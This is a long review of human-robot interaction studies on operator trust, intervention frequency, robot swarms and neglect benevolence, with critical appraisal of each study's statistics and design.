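Failure can also make people less willing to step in. Morales and colleagues asked 64 people, one at a time, to play a customer while Baxter, an industrial robot larger than most humans, packed 11 grocery items. The experimenters scripted the robot's failures and told participants to feel free to help if it needed help.

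Every participant saw three failures. In one, the robot threatened the participant, either by throwing a foam potato over her left shoulder or by swinging a box of cereal close to her. In another, it damaged the shopping, either by crushing a bag of crisps or by pushing the whole grocery bag off the table. In the third, which was harmless, the robot failed twice to pick up a small cereal box, and its third attempt worked only if the participant had placed the box in or under the gripper.

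Of the 32 participants who experienced the harmless failure first, 26 (81%) helped, compared with 19 of the 32 (59%) who experienced it last, after the threat and the damage.

The evidence for this drop is weak. A one-sided test gave p = 0.0497, and a two-sided test would double that to about 0.10. People who encountered the cereal box last had also been standing there longer, which gave them more time to grow suspicious. Of the 64 participants, 31 didn't believe the failures were accidental. Adding a third group that watched ten items go smoothly before the box fell would have shown how much of the drop came from time alone.

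Fear may still have played a part. When the robot threatened them, 53 of the 64 visibly moved away. One reported being "ready to dodge any more projectiles". However, only 17 people said the failures had discouraged them from helping, and 11 of those helped anyway.

The order of the failures had no effect on how trustworthy people said the robot was. We can learn little from this, because both groups had seen all three failures by the time they answered. As on the slalom course, a questionnaire at the end could not measure how much people trusted the robot earlier, such as when the cereal box fell.

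### Taking over and helping

Taking over from a robot and helping it with a task involve different amounts of reliance on it. A slalom driver who takes over no longer depends on the robot to choose the turn. A customer who puts a box into Baxter's gripper relies on the arm to do the rest safely, a few inches from her hand. Lower trust therefore gives the driver a reason to act and the customer a reason to keep back. If a researcher counted both acts as "stepping in", failure would appear to increase intervention in one setting and reduce it in the other, even though people may have been relying less on the robot in both.

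The slalom driver was also safely out of the robot's reach and had a control that changed who was steering, whereas the customer could intervene only by reaching into the robot's workspace. Wrong turns reduced the driver's pay, but the customer lost nothing if the cereal stayed on the table. Because all these differences occurred together, nobody can say which matters most. Giving Baxter's customers a stop button would test whether fear kept them back. If it did, earlier threats should make them press the button more often and help with the box less often.

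Frightening people does more harm to a robot's work when the robot depends on their help than when they can simply take control of it. Each time someone refuses to help, another task is left unfinished, and the next observer sees a robot that fails even more. This would be a reinforcing loop, but it could not develop in Morales and colleagues' study because the robot's failures were scripted.

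## Two operators and 24 search robots: a model of the whole loop

In the slalom and grocery experiments, the robots failed at points the researchers had chosen, whatever the people did. In a simulated search-and-rescue experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the robots chose their own routes, but the operators could drive them somewhere else, which changed what the robots searched next. *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust on Performance in Multiple Robot Control* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) uses data from this experiment to model a loop in which the robots' results affect the operator's trust, her trust affects how often she takes over, and her takeovers affect the results.

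### Searching a building in pairs

*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) reports on 48 people who worked in pairs, each pair supervising 24 simulated robots. The robots could map a building, plan their own routes and send back video. The operators searched the camera feeds for 34 victims and marked those they found on a map. To mark a victim, an operator selected the robot, drove it by hand until the victim was back in view and placed the mark. Operators could also take over a robot at any other time and drive it to a part of the building it had missed.

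Each pair did three 25-minute trials in the same building, with the victims in new places each time. Some pairs shared all 24 robots, and in others each person had 12. In one trial, the program did nothing when an operator stayed with one robot for more than 30 seconds. In another, it showed a notice suggesting that she move on, and in the third it switched her to a different robot five seconds after the notice.

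Operators spent most of each 1,500-second trial driving robots by hand, an average of 1,167 seconds for those with 12 robots each and 1,055 for those who shared all 24. But there were 12 robots for every operator, so if they spread this time evenly, each robot had a human driver for only about a minute and a half per trial and drove itself for the other 23 minutes or so.

Operators spent more time on teleoperation with each trial. In interviews, many participants said that the route planner did a poor job and couldn't be trusted. They complained that robots returned to places already explored, sometimes several times, and left others unexplored. Gao and colleagues concluded that operators lost trust over the three trials and teleoperated more as a result.

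The complaints make this plausible, but teleoperation might have increased even if trust had stayed the same. The building didn't change between trials, so by the third the operators knew its layout and could better judge where a robot should go. The number of victims found also changed with the order of the trials, which the 2012 paper attributes to learning, and each victim found required some driving.

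### Who drove most, and what they found

To build the model, Gao and colleagues counted each operator's teleoperation actions per minute and used a clustering algorithm to group the 144 trials (48 people, three trials each) by how that count changed over time. They set aside seven unusual trials, which left three groups with low, medium and high teleoperation.

The low group found significantly fewer victims than the other two. The high group found no more than the medium group but reported more time pressure. Gao and colleagues describe this as higher workload, but time pressure was the only one of the six NASA-TLX ratings that differed significantly between the groups, and the overall score did not differ significantly.

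The low group's poor searching could have caused its low teleoperation count, rather than the reverse. Driving a robot was part of marking a victim, so an operator who spotted few victims had fewer reasons to drive.

The result also depends on how one measures teleoperation. In 2012, Gao and colleagues measured it as time spent driving and found only a weak correlation with the number of victims each operator marked (r = 0.19). A pair's combined driving time did not correlate significantly with the number of victims the pair found. It did correlate with the share of the building explored (r = 0.43), which in turn correlated with victims found (r = 0.47). If driving helped only by extending the search, the expected correlation between driving and victims would be about 0.43 × 0.47 = 0.20. Data from 24 pairs over three trials can't reliably detect such a small correlation, so driving may still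 have a modest benefit.

The 30-second notices give better evidence on the second link, because the researchers decided which trials had them. With suggestions, operators drove about 42 times per trial, for 29 seconds on average. With forced switches, they drove 50 times, for 22 seconds on average, possibly in part because some went straight back to the robot the program had taken them from. Without notices, they drove less often and for longer each time. The number of victims found did not differ significantly between these conditions. At least within this range, how often operators took over seems to have mattered less than the comparison of the three groups suggests.

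### The model step by step

The model uses system dynamics, a method that treats a process as quantities and their rates of change, and calculates them in small time steps. Andrew Clare, one of its authors, developed a closely related model in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), which gives the equations in more detail.

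The model begins with the search. The robots have a base search speed, and the operator adds to it. The discovery rate is this combined speed multiplied by the fraction of victims not yet found, so discovery slows as fewer victims remain.

The operator judges the robots by comparing this rate with the one she expected:

perceived capability (C) = actual discovery rate / expected discovery rate

If she expects the team to find one victim a minute and it finds two in five minutes, C is 40%. Her trust, T, then moves towards C with a delay:

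dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

The time constant τ (tau) measures trust inertia in seconds. If C stays the same, trust closes about 63% of the gap in τ seconds, so trust changes slowly when τ is large.

The lower the operator's trust, the more often she teleoperates, up to a fixed maximum. Teleoperating more increases her contribution to the search but also her workload, which the model calculates from the number of teleoperations. Up to a workload of 70%, the extra work does little harm. Above that, each teleoperation contributes less, and in Clare's version the operator's contribution reaches zero at 100%. The 70% threshold comes from earlier research on operators' workload, not from the search experiment.

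A rough calculation shows how this threshold can give the medium and high groups similar results in the model, even though one group works much harder. If the value of each teleoperation stays constant up to 70% workload and then falls in a straight line to zero at 100%, an operator at 70% contributes 70 units. At 80% she does more teleoperations, but each is worth only two thirds as much, so she contributes about 53 units (80 × 2/3), the same as she would at 53% workload.

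### How slowly trust moves

Gao and colleagues gave each group its own starting trust and its own time constant. The last column of this table shows where trust would end up if perceived capability stayed at 40% throughout the trial, an assumption made only to simplify the arithmetic.

| Teleoperation group | Starting trust | τ | Trust after 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5,400 s | about 82% |
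| Medium | 60% | 3,600 s | about 53% |
| High | 15% | 1,800 s | about 29% |

The figures come from solving the trust equation, which gives T = C + (T₀ − C)e^(−t/τ), where T₀ is the starting trust and t is 1,500 seconds. For the low group, T is 40 + 55 × 0.76, or about 82.

All three operators have been watching equally capable robots, but after 25 minutes the most trusting and the least trusting are still 53 percentage points apart. The operator who began at 95% would need about an hour to lose half of her excess trust. The one who began at 15% has become more trusting, because the robots perform better than she first expected. She will gradually drive them less, though still more than the others do, so an operator can intervene often even while her trust is rising.

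In the model, C changes during the trial partly because fewer victims are left to find. The pairs with the best averages found just under 23 of the 34 victims, which left about a third. The same searching would then find victims at a third of the original rate. If an operator still expected the original rate, C would drop from 100% to about 33% even if the robots searched as well as ever. A sensible operator would lower her expectations, but the 2013 model keeps them fixed.

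Clare lets the operator's expectations drift towards what the operator perceives. This is more realistic, and it creates another reinforcing loop. When results get worse, the operator comes to expect less, becomes satisfied with the robots again and intervenes less, which makes the results worse still.

C also includes the operator's own help. If she drives a robot to a hidden victim, the discovery rate rises and so does her trust in the automation according to the model, though she might well credit herself instead. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, people's trust ratings were lowest after they had interrupted the robot, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which successful takeovers restore trust.

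### Can intervention run away?

The trust loop is balancing. When the robots find fewer victims than expected, trust falls, the operator drives more and the discovery rate recovers.

Gao and colleagues' diagram also marks the overload loop as balancing, but its steps form a reinforcing loop. Once the operator is overloaded, more driving reduces her contribution, so the team finds fewer victims, her trust falls and she drives even more. Clare's thesis, from later the same year, calls the loop reinforcing and describes a tipping point beyond which working harder to correct poor results makes them worse.

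So the model allows runaway intervention, but only within limits. The maximum number of teleoperations caps it, and trust changes too slowly for much of a spiral to develop in one trial, since even the shortest time constant is 30 minutes. The experiment didn't show a spiral either. If the high group had passed the tipping point, it would probably have found fewer victims than the medium group, and it didn't.

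### How much the fit proves

For each group, the model came within 2.3% of the final number of victims found. It also closely matched the growth in that number over the trial, with an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the model accounts for) between 0.985 and 0.998. But many models will fit a running total well, because it can only go up. Even the best-fitting straight line has an R² of about 0.98 for a total that climbs to two thirds of its limit and slows down in the way the model assumes.

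Teleoperation is a harder test, and the model fit it unevenly. R² was 0.81 for the medium group, 0.41 for the high group and 0.20 for the low group. Gao and colleagues reasonably point out that the low group's teleoperation hardly changed during the trial, so there was little variation to explain. The model missed a slow start in the high group, and leaving out the first two minutes reduced its error by 31%. Clare's version fit better, with R² values of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.23 in the same order. But it also had more quantities to adjust, such as the operator's initial expectations, so a closer fit was likely even if the extra parts were wrong.

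A more serious problem is that nobody measured trust. Gao and colleagues sorted the trials by how much people drove, assumed that those who drove most trusted the robots least, and chose trust values that fitted the driving. Renaming T "willingness to let the robots drive" would leave every curve the same, so the good fit isn't evidence that distrust made people take over. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one data set isn't enough to validate a model, and they don't claim that starting trust and inertia are the only quantities that could separate the groups.

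The model also has only one operator, whereas people in the experiment worked in pairs. Clare dealt with this by giving the simulated operator 17 victims, half of the total. But when two people share 24 robots, one may drive very little because her partner has got there first, and in a model with only one operator this may look like trust in the robots. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, which used the same arrangement of pairs and robots, Gao, Cummings and Solovey significantly improved a different simulation by adding "backup" behaviour.

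### Changing trust and command rates on purpose

Clare's thesis provides some of the tests that the search experiment lacks. These tests used a different simulation, in which one person and an automated scheduler directed a small team of unmanned vehicles looking for moving targets. The operator couldn't steer the vehicles, but she could create search tasks that sent them to places she chose, and she could ask the scheduler for a new plan.

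In one mission, an "obedient" operator accepted every plan and created no search tasks, which showed what the vehicles could achieve without her ideas. They covered 56.2% of the area. Ordinary operators averaged 61.7%, and the best group reached 76.6%. The weakest group covered only 53.2%, slightly less than the obedient operator, even though its members had created search tasks. If that difference is real, a few badly chosen interventions are worse than none, so the number of interventions isn't all that matters. But with only one obedient mission to compare against, a difference of three percentage points is weak evidence.

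Another experiment varied the command rate directly. Thirty-one people each did two 10-minute missions. In one, they were prompted to look at a new schedule every 30 seconds, and in the other, every 45 seconds. With the faster prompts, they asked for new plans more often and were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission, but their performance was not significantly different. Clare takes this as support for the overload loop. That may be right, but a new plan every 45 seconds may already have been enough, so that more plans added little.

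The most useful test changed people's trust in the scheduler without changing the vehicles. After training, some of the 48 participants read favourable comments about the scheduler from earlier users, some read complaints, and some read nothing. During the missions, a pop-up window asked them every two minutes how much they trusted the scheduler. Because the scheduler was known to be imperfect, the model predicted that people who read complaints would step in more and so cover more of the area. Its predictions for area coverage were 68.6% after complaints, 62.7% after no comments and 60.3% after praise.

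Clare reports that people who often played video games were more inclined to overtrust the automation. Among these gamers, those who had read complaints performed 10% better than those who had read praise. Both groups used the same scheduler, so this is better evidence that trust affects results than anything in the 24-robot experiment. But the gamers were only part of a sample of 48 people at one university. The result also depends on the scheduler having weaknesses that people could correct. With a scheduler that rarely needed help, the same complaints might have led people to interfere with good plans.

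### Telling operators where to look

Gao and colleagues' model uses the number of teleoperations, but not which robot the operator chose or when. A minute spent driving a robot near an unexplored room helps the search more than a minute spent driving one in a corridor the team has already searched. If a computer could identify the robot that most needed attention, the operator might achieve more without intervening more often.

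Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, studied people supervising simulated robots that could find their own way through a maze but needed a person to give them goals and help them pick up objects. Operators had eight minutes to collect as many of 22 objects as possible and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. In an initial study with 16 people, scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, many operators sent in too many robots and couldn't get them all out in time. They could have left two robots idle, but only three people chose to use fewer robots than they had.

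The researchers used data from that study to simulate how the eight robots' states changed while someone was helping them and while they were on their own. They searched for the best order of priorities for each minute of the mission, such as helping robots pick up objects before sending in new ones. With 24 possible orders per minute, there were about 110 billion possible plans for the whole mission. The simulation predicted that the best plan they found would raise the average score by nearly three points.

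Twelve new people then tried three versions of the controls. In manual mode, they chose the robots themselves. In guided mode, the program highlighted the robots it recommended, but people could choose any robot. In automatic mode, they pressed "Next" and the program chose.

The predicted gain didn't appear. Scores did not differ significantly between the three modes, and the average was lowest in automatic mode. People spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode, apparently because they had to work out what was happening with a robot they hadn't chosen. The simulation had assumed that changing the order of visits would not affect how long each visit lasted.

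People rated their workload lowest in automatic mode, but eight of the 12 liked it least, and many were frustrated that they couldn't go to the robot they wanted. Eight preferred guided mode, although they followed its advice only about 60% of the time. Even in manual mode, where they couldn't see the advice, their choices matched it about 50% of the time. Some said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they would have missed.

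Crandall and colleagues conclude that such a model should "guide rather than dictate". The scores alone don't support this, because guidance didn't improve them either, and 12 people are too few to rule out a useful difference. The 24-robot experiment gives it mixed support. When operators each had their own 12 robots, they took an average of 88 seconds to mark a victim after it came into view if the program suggested switches, 103 seconds if it gave no notices and 129 seconds if it forced switches. But pairs who shared the robots tended to find the most victims with forced switches, a pattern that was not statistically significant.

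The stronger argument for leaving the choice to the operator is that the computed plan's predictions easily went wrong. Between Crandall and colleagues' two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive. This cut the average time operators took to find a city on a map, one of their tasks, from 20 seconds to 15, which was enough to make the simulation's original forecast of the scores inaccurate. An operator who can ignore a recommendation has a chance to make up for an error like that, even if she doesn't know what caused it.

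## Commanding a robot swarm too often

When an operator in the MIT experiment drove one of her search robots by hand, the others carried on because each planned its own route. Robots in a swarm depend on one another much more. They are usually simple machines that follow local rules, such as steering the same way as their neighbours, and these rules produce the group's movement. The operator commands the whole group, so each command can disturb every robot at once and upset the agreement between them, which takes time to form again. If she sends the next command too soon, she interrupts the swarm while it is still carrying out the last one.

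### How robots agree on a heading

Suppose three robots stand in a row, and each can sense only the robots next to it. The operator orders them to drive north. Two point north, but the robot at one end has a faulty compass and points 60° east of north. Every two seconds, each robot replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours' headings.

| Averaging rounds | Robot with faulty compass | Middle robot | Robot at the other end |
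|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 30° | 20° | 0° |
| 2 | 25° | 17° | 10° |
| 3 | 21° | 17° | 13° |
| Many | 17° | 17° | 17° |

The robots end up on the same heading, but it is 17° off course. Averaging removes the differences between robots and leaves the error they share. In a large swarm this matters less, because independent errors mostly cancel. If 40 robots' headings count equally, their shared error is typically about a sixth of a single robot's.

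In a real swarm, each robot's neighbours change as the robots move. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (2003) that the headings still converge as long as chains of neighbours link all the robots often enough. If the swarm splits permanently, it can settle on two different headings.

How fast the robots agree depends on how well their links connect them, which researchers measure with λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a graph's Laplacian. The graph has a dot for each robot and a line between any two that can sense each other. Its Laplacian is a square table with each robot's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two robots share a line, and 0 everywhere else. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. λ₂ is also 0 if the swarm has split into separate groups, and above 0 if a chain of neighbours joins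 every robot to every other. For three robots, λ₂ is 1 if they form a row in which each senses only those next to it, and 3 if they all sense one another. For 40 robots, it is about 0.006 in such a row and 40 if they all sense one another.

In the simplest continuous form of averaging, with fixed links, disagreement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₂t), where t is the time in seconds. Suppose it shrinks exactly as e^(−0.1t), and each new command puts it back to its starting value. If commands come every T seconds, the average disagreement between them, as a share of the starting value, is

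(1 − e^(−0.1T)) / 0.1T

The average is 63% with a command every 10 seconds and 32% with a command every 30 seconds. By the end of each 30-second interval, only 5% is left.

This sum leaves out the drawback of waiting. A swarm moving at half a metre per second covers 15 metres in 30 seconds, possibly in a direction the operator no longer wants.

### Fewer commands, a better-connected swarm and fewer targets

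In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square in search of 40 targets. A target counted as found only when six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could drive past a target without it counting.

People steered the swarm by giving it a heading. Each robot interpreted the heading using its own faulty sense of direction, which was often wrong by tens of degrees. Every two seconds, it then averaged its heading with those of neighbours within 4 metres. Each new command brought the errors back, and the averaging had to start again.

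Operators could also tell the robots to keep their spacing. Robots closer than 1.5 metres then moved apart, and those more than 3 metres apart moved closer. This helped hold the swarm together, but it interfered with the averaging, because the robots worked out their neighbours' headings by watching them move. The researchers therefore let the operator decide when to turn spacing on.

Each person did one mission with no delay and one in which commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the display was 10 seconds out of date, so the effect of a command took 20 seconds to appear. A third mission had the same delays, but the display also showed where each robot would be by the time the operator's next command could take effect if it kept its present heading and speed.

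| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity (λ₂) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of target-rich regions (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

With the delay, people gave about a third fewer commands and the swarm was better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence. These robots settled while they were left alone, whereas independent robots get worse the longer they go without attention, which is why neglect time matters for independent robots.

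People also found fewer targets with the delay, so the study doesn't show that giving fewer commands is better overall. It doesn't show that it's worse either, because the delay both made people wait and gave them old information to steer by. The predictive display helps separate these effects. With it, people gave nearly as few commands as in the other delayed mission, but the number of targets they found didn't differ significantly from the number without a delay. Old information was therefore probably the main reason the delay reduced the number of targets found. But a sample of 21 could easily miss a small difference, and Walker and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between the two delayed missions.

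Waiting may not account for all of the gain in connectivity either. The delay reduced the number of heading commands but didn't seem to change how often people turned spacing on. If so, they turned it on after a larger share of their heading commands, and people who did that generally had better-connected swarms. An experimenter could measure the effect of waiting alone by removing the delay and blocking new headings for a set time after each command.

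Using spacing more often had both benefits and drawbacks. Walker and colleagues divided the missions into three equal groups by how often spacing followed a heading command. The group that used spacing least covered less ground, but 74% of its heading commands led to agreement. The group that used it most strayed further from the heading the operator wanted. All three groups found similar numbers of targets. Connectivity alone would have been a poor basis for ranking these operators.

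### A reinforcing loop that nobody has tested

Commands could lead to more commands here. Suppose an operator orders the swarm east, and the robots set off in scattered directions. She thinks the order has failed and repeats it. The identical order brings back the errors that the robots had begun to average away, so she soon sees them scatter again.

Scattering could slow agreement after the next command, because robots that lose sight of each other leave the swarm with fewer links. Two robots that start side by side and move at half a metre per second on headings 60° apart separate by half a metre every second, so they would lose sight of each other in eight seconds if neither changed course. In the earlier calculation, if the rate at which disagreement shrinks halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the average disagreement rises from 63% to 79% when commands come every 10 seconds.

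This can only happen, though, if a ragged swarm makes people send more commands, and the swarm experiments mainly test how commands affect the swarm. Walker and colleagues changed the delay, saw that people commanded less often and measured the swarm's connectivity. They didn't make the swarm more ragged in some missions than in others to see how people reacted. Researchers could test this by giving the robots large heading errors in half the missions, chosen at random, and counting the commands in the first 30 seconds. People might well send fewer, because they may realise that the swarm needs time.

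A swarm could also affect its operator by changing how much she has to watch, for example when robots fail or join the mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied this effect online with 34 people. In each seven-second clip, between 4 and 24 simulated drones crossed the screen and one vanished. Participants reported the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

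When a clip had slightly fewer drones than the one before, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the number stayed the same. When a clip had slightly more drones, they tended to rate their workload the same or lower. The effect faded when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues suggest that effort from the previous clip lingers and that a big change resets it. People may also have repeated roughly the same rating when two clips looked much alike. The researchers call the results for small changes "modest" and report no significance tests for them.

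If workload does linger, an operator whose swarm has just shrunk may still feel overloaded for a while. That could lead her to check or command the swarm more often or less often, but we can't tell which from this study because its participants only watched. Hunt and colleagues also suggest deliberately making large changes in swarm size to clear the lingering workload. This seems risky, since some participants described sudden increases as stressful, and large increases made people less accurate.

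### When to send the next command

Two years after Walker and colleagues' experiment, some of the same researchers defined neglect benevolence mathematically in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014). They proved that it exists in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time for an input.

Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, a set of slides by one of the co-authors, defines neglect benevolence using the rules by which the system moves, a measure of performance such as the time taken to reach a goal, one human input and the desired goal. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the input in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. According to Sycara, every stable linear time-invariant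 system does, meaning every system that settles by itself and follows linear rules that don't change over time.

A single robot on a straight track shows why. Its goal is at the 0-metre mark, and it starts 10 metres away. Each second it moves at a speed equal to a tenth of the remaining distance, so it slows down as it approaches. The operator now wants it to go somewhere else. The table gives the total time until the robot comes within 10 centimetres of the new goal and stays there.

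| New goal | Command sent at once | Command sent after 9.2 s | Command sent after 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-metre mark | 41 s | 9 s | 53 s |
| 15-metre mark | 39 s | 56 s | 69 s |

If the operator sends the robot to the 4-metre mark at once, it slows down early and approaches the mark slowly. If she waits, it moves faster on the way to its old goal and passes the 4-metre mark after 9.2 seconds, when she can tell it to stay there. If she waits 20 seconds, it has gone too far and must come back. The 15-metre mark lies in the other direction, so waiting to send the robot there only makes things worse. The proof therefore shows that waiting can help in any such system, but not that it helps from every state.

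The reason for waiting also differs from the one in the target search, where Walker and colleagues' robots needed time to recover from the last command. The old command happens to be taking the robot on the track towards the new goal, and the robot has nothing to recover from.

Both reasons could apply to the same swarm. In one change of formation shown in Sycara's slides, 10.0 seconds was too early for the new command and 20.6 seconds was the best time. In another example, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command came later. Sycara notes that some deadlines can only be met by delaying the input, though an operator with a strict deadline might well feel that she had no time to wait.

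*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) compared people's timing with the calculated optimum in a task where the operator had to redirect a swarm into a new shape while it was still forming another. People learned to come close to the best time without an algorithm's help. They did better with displays that showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. This makes sense because robots changing formation don't all move the same way, so it's hard to see at a glance how far they have got.

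*Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues, 2018) reports that people's inputs in the 2015 experiment almost always came before the best time. An operator with the same habit might command too often on a long mission, but the experiment can't show this because its task was about when to make a particular change.

Li and colleagues tested computer help with a related problem. Their 21 participants planned a sequence of behaviours, such as flocking east or moving closer together, that would take ten simulated robots past obstacles to a goal. Eleven could ask an algorithm to choose the behaviours but still had to decide how long each should last. On average, they used the algorithm for only a quarter of their sequences. The groups with and without it did not differ significantly in path length or completion time.

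The low use is understandable. The algorithm took up to eight seconds to return a path, and people still had to choose the durations, although they had found timing difficult in 2015. If the durations were too short for the robots to reach the goal, the algorithm returned the path that ended closest to it, which could leave the robots behind an obvious obstacle. People who used the algorithm often found shorter paths, but they had chosen how often to use it, so they may just have been better at the task.

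A simpler aid could show how settled the swarm is. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating current neglect benevolence from the time since the last intervention, how accurately the swarm follows its heading and how well it holds together. An operator who could see that the robots were still settling would have a reason to leave them alone. The estimate would be less useful when the swarm was settling on the wrong course, because a single measure of agreement would be just as high as on the right one.

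Designers can also shorten the wait by changing how a command travels through the swarm. Sycara compares two methods. In one, robots recognise a leader and pass on its command. In the other, they only average with their neighbours, unaware that one of them is a leader. In her illustration, the command took 20 rounds to travel through the swarm when robots recognised the leader and 4,000 when they averaged. But averaging coped better with errors, and the swarm that copied its leader spread out more when there were errors. A faster response may therefore leave the operator with a less cohesive group.

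### Limiting what the operator can do

Another approach is to let people give commands whenever they like but reduce how much each command can change. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) tested this in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, using simulated robots modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. The robots leave a central hub to explore, return to report how good each site is and recruit others to inspect it. The swarm chooses a site once enough robots support it.

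The operator influences the robots by placing beacons on a map. A weak beacon attracts most exploring robots that come near it. A strong beacon also calls robots out of the hub, and those robots ignore any site outside the beacon's area. In one simulation, traps surrounded the best site, and a programmed operator kept trying to send robots there. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one.

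But the programmed operator kept sending robots to their destruction. A person might have noticed that they weren't coming back, since the display showed how many robots left and entered the hub in each direction. The result shows how much damage an uncorrected bad command can do, which is part of the second link, but not how often people would make the mistake.

Ashcraft and colleagues then added a limiter to the strong beacon. It let only one to five robots leave in a given direction in response to a beacon until robots that had gone that way returned, so few would follow robots that never came back. The limiter was tested with two programmed operators, one stubborn and one that learned from the robots' reports. With the stubborn operator, the swarm chose the best site in 52% of runs, up from 33% or 34% without the limiter. With the other, it did so in 63%, up from 42% or 46%.

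The limiter didn't work with people in the user study, where 36 participants each did three missions with 100 robots and strong beacons. One group could place up to eight beacons at a time, a second could place one, and a third could place one with the limiter on. The map was accurate in one mission, left out the best site and some others in another, and gave most or all sites the wrong quality in the third.

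| Beacons allowed | Best site chosen, accurate map | Best site chosen, sites missing | Best site chosen, wrong qualities | Beacons per minute | Missions with no choice in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to eight | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 19.5 | 7 of 36 |
| One | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 4.9 | 1 of 36 |
| One, with limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5.7 | 6 of 36 |

In simulations without an operator, the swarm chose the best site about 34% of the time, so people usually helped. The best level of influence seems to depend on what they knew. With an accurate map, one beacon at a time was enough to point the robots towards the best site. With a bad map, people who could place eight beacons used them to explore and check the sites. A robot or program that treated every extra command as interference would have hindered this exploration and checking.

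The best evidence of harm from too many commands comes from the missions with an accurate map, though it is inconclusive. People with eight beacons failed in six of 12 missions, and in four of those six the swarm never made a choice. With one beacon and no limiter, people succeeded in 11 of 12 missions, and the swarm always chose in time. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators could prevent a decision by continually placing beacons over many sites or a single one. But the difference in missions without a choice, four against none, could be chance (p is about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). The difference in success wasn't significant either; only eight of the 36 comparisons were.

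Too little influence could also prevent a decision. Sometimes the robots divided their support between two similar sites, and people with the limiter couldn't redirect enough robots to break the tie. Tests with programmed operators hadn't shown how serious this problem would be. Like the computed attention plan for maze robots, the limiter looked better in simulation than it did with people.

How much human control helps a swarm also depends on the environment. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, review an experiment in which people moved a swarm around several environments, either by letting it disperse on its own or by sending robots to chosen points. Environments with many obstacles and narrow passages required some human control, but too much of it prevented the automatic dispersion from taking effect, and performance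 fell. In another experiment they describe, foraging swarms did best without an operator in simple environments and with one in complex environments.

### Commanding a shepherd instead

An operator may need fewer commands if a single capable robot carries them out. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) tried this in virtual reality in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, with a flock of 25 simulated animals that couldn't receive commands. The animals fled when a helper robot came near, so it herded them like a sheepdog.

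Twenty-four people controlled the helper in two ways. They steered it continuously with a joystick, or pressed a button to make it circle the flock to the left or right, drive the flock towards a pen, or stop. After a button press, the helper kept adjusting its path to the shape of the flock until they pressed another button. In 90 seconds, people penned an average of 20 animals with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the buttons, at 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale.

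The buttons reduced the need for constant steering, but they also had herding tactics built in, such as staying outside the flock and pushing from behind. Joystick users had to work these out for themselves in a short practice trial. Yadav and colleagues also didn't report how often people pressed the buttons. So the doubled score is good evidence for this set of commands, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving the helper alone between commands.

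They also argue that the buttons made performance more robust when the flock tended to scatter, but their analysis gives little support for this. Although people penned fewer animals from the looser flock, the advantage of the buttons did not differ significantly between the two flocks (p = 0.133).

The looser flock also caused a problem for the helper, which steered by the flock's centre. One straggler could shift the calculated centre enough to affect the helper's path, so the researchers made the helper ignore groups of fewer than three. Someone then has to notice the stragglers and decide whether to go back for them. Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining it with the buttons.

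## Carrying a table and steering by joystick: when both partners adapt

The herding robot in virtual reality simply followed the latest button press. A robot that shares a task with one person can also learn about her from her commands. If its planner rates another course of action higher than hers, the robot can stick to that course briefly and see whether she changes her mind. If she repeats her command, the robot can give way. Stefanos Nikolaidis, David Hsu, Siddhartha Srinivasa and their colleagues built and tested robots that work like this.

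### The chance that a person switches

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) uses the example of a person and HERB, a mobile robot with arms, carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces either towards the door or away from it. HERB's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the door only in the first position, so the robot's planner favours that one. A partner who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer the second. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

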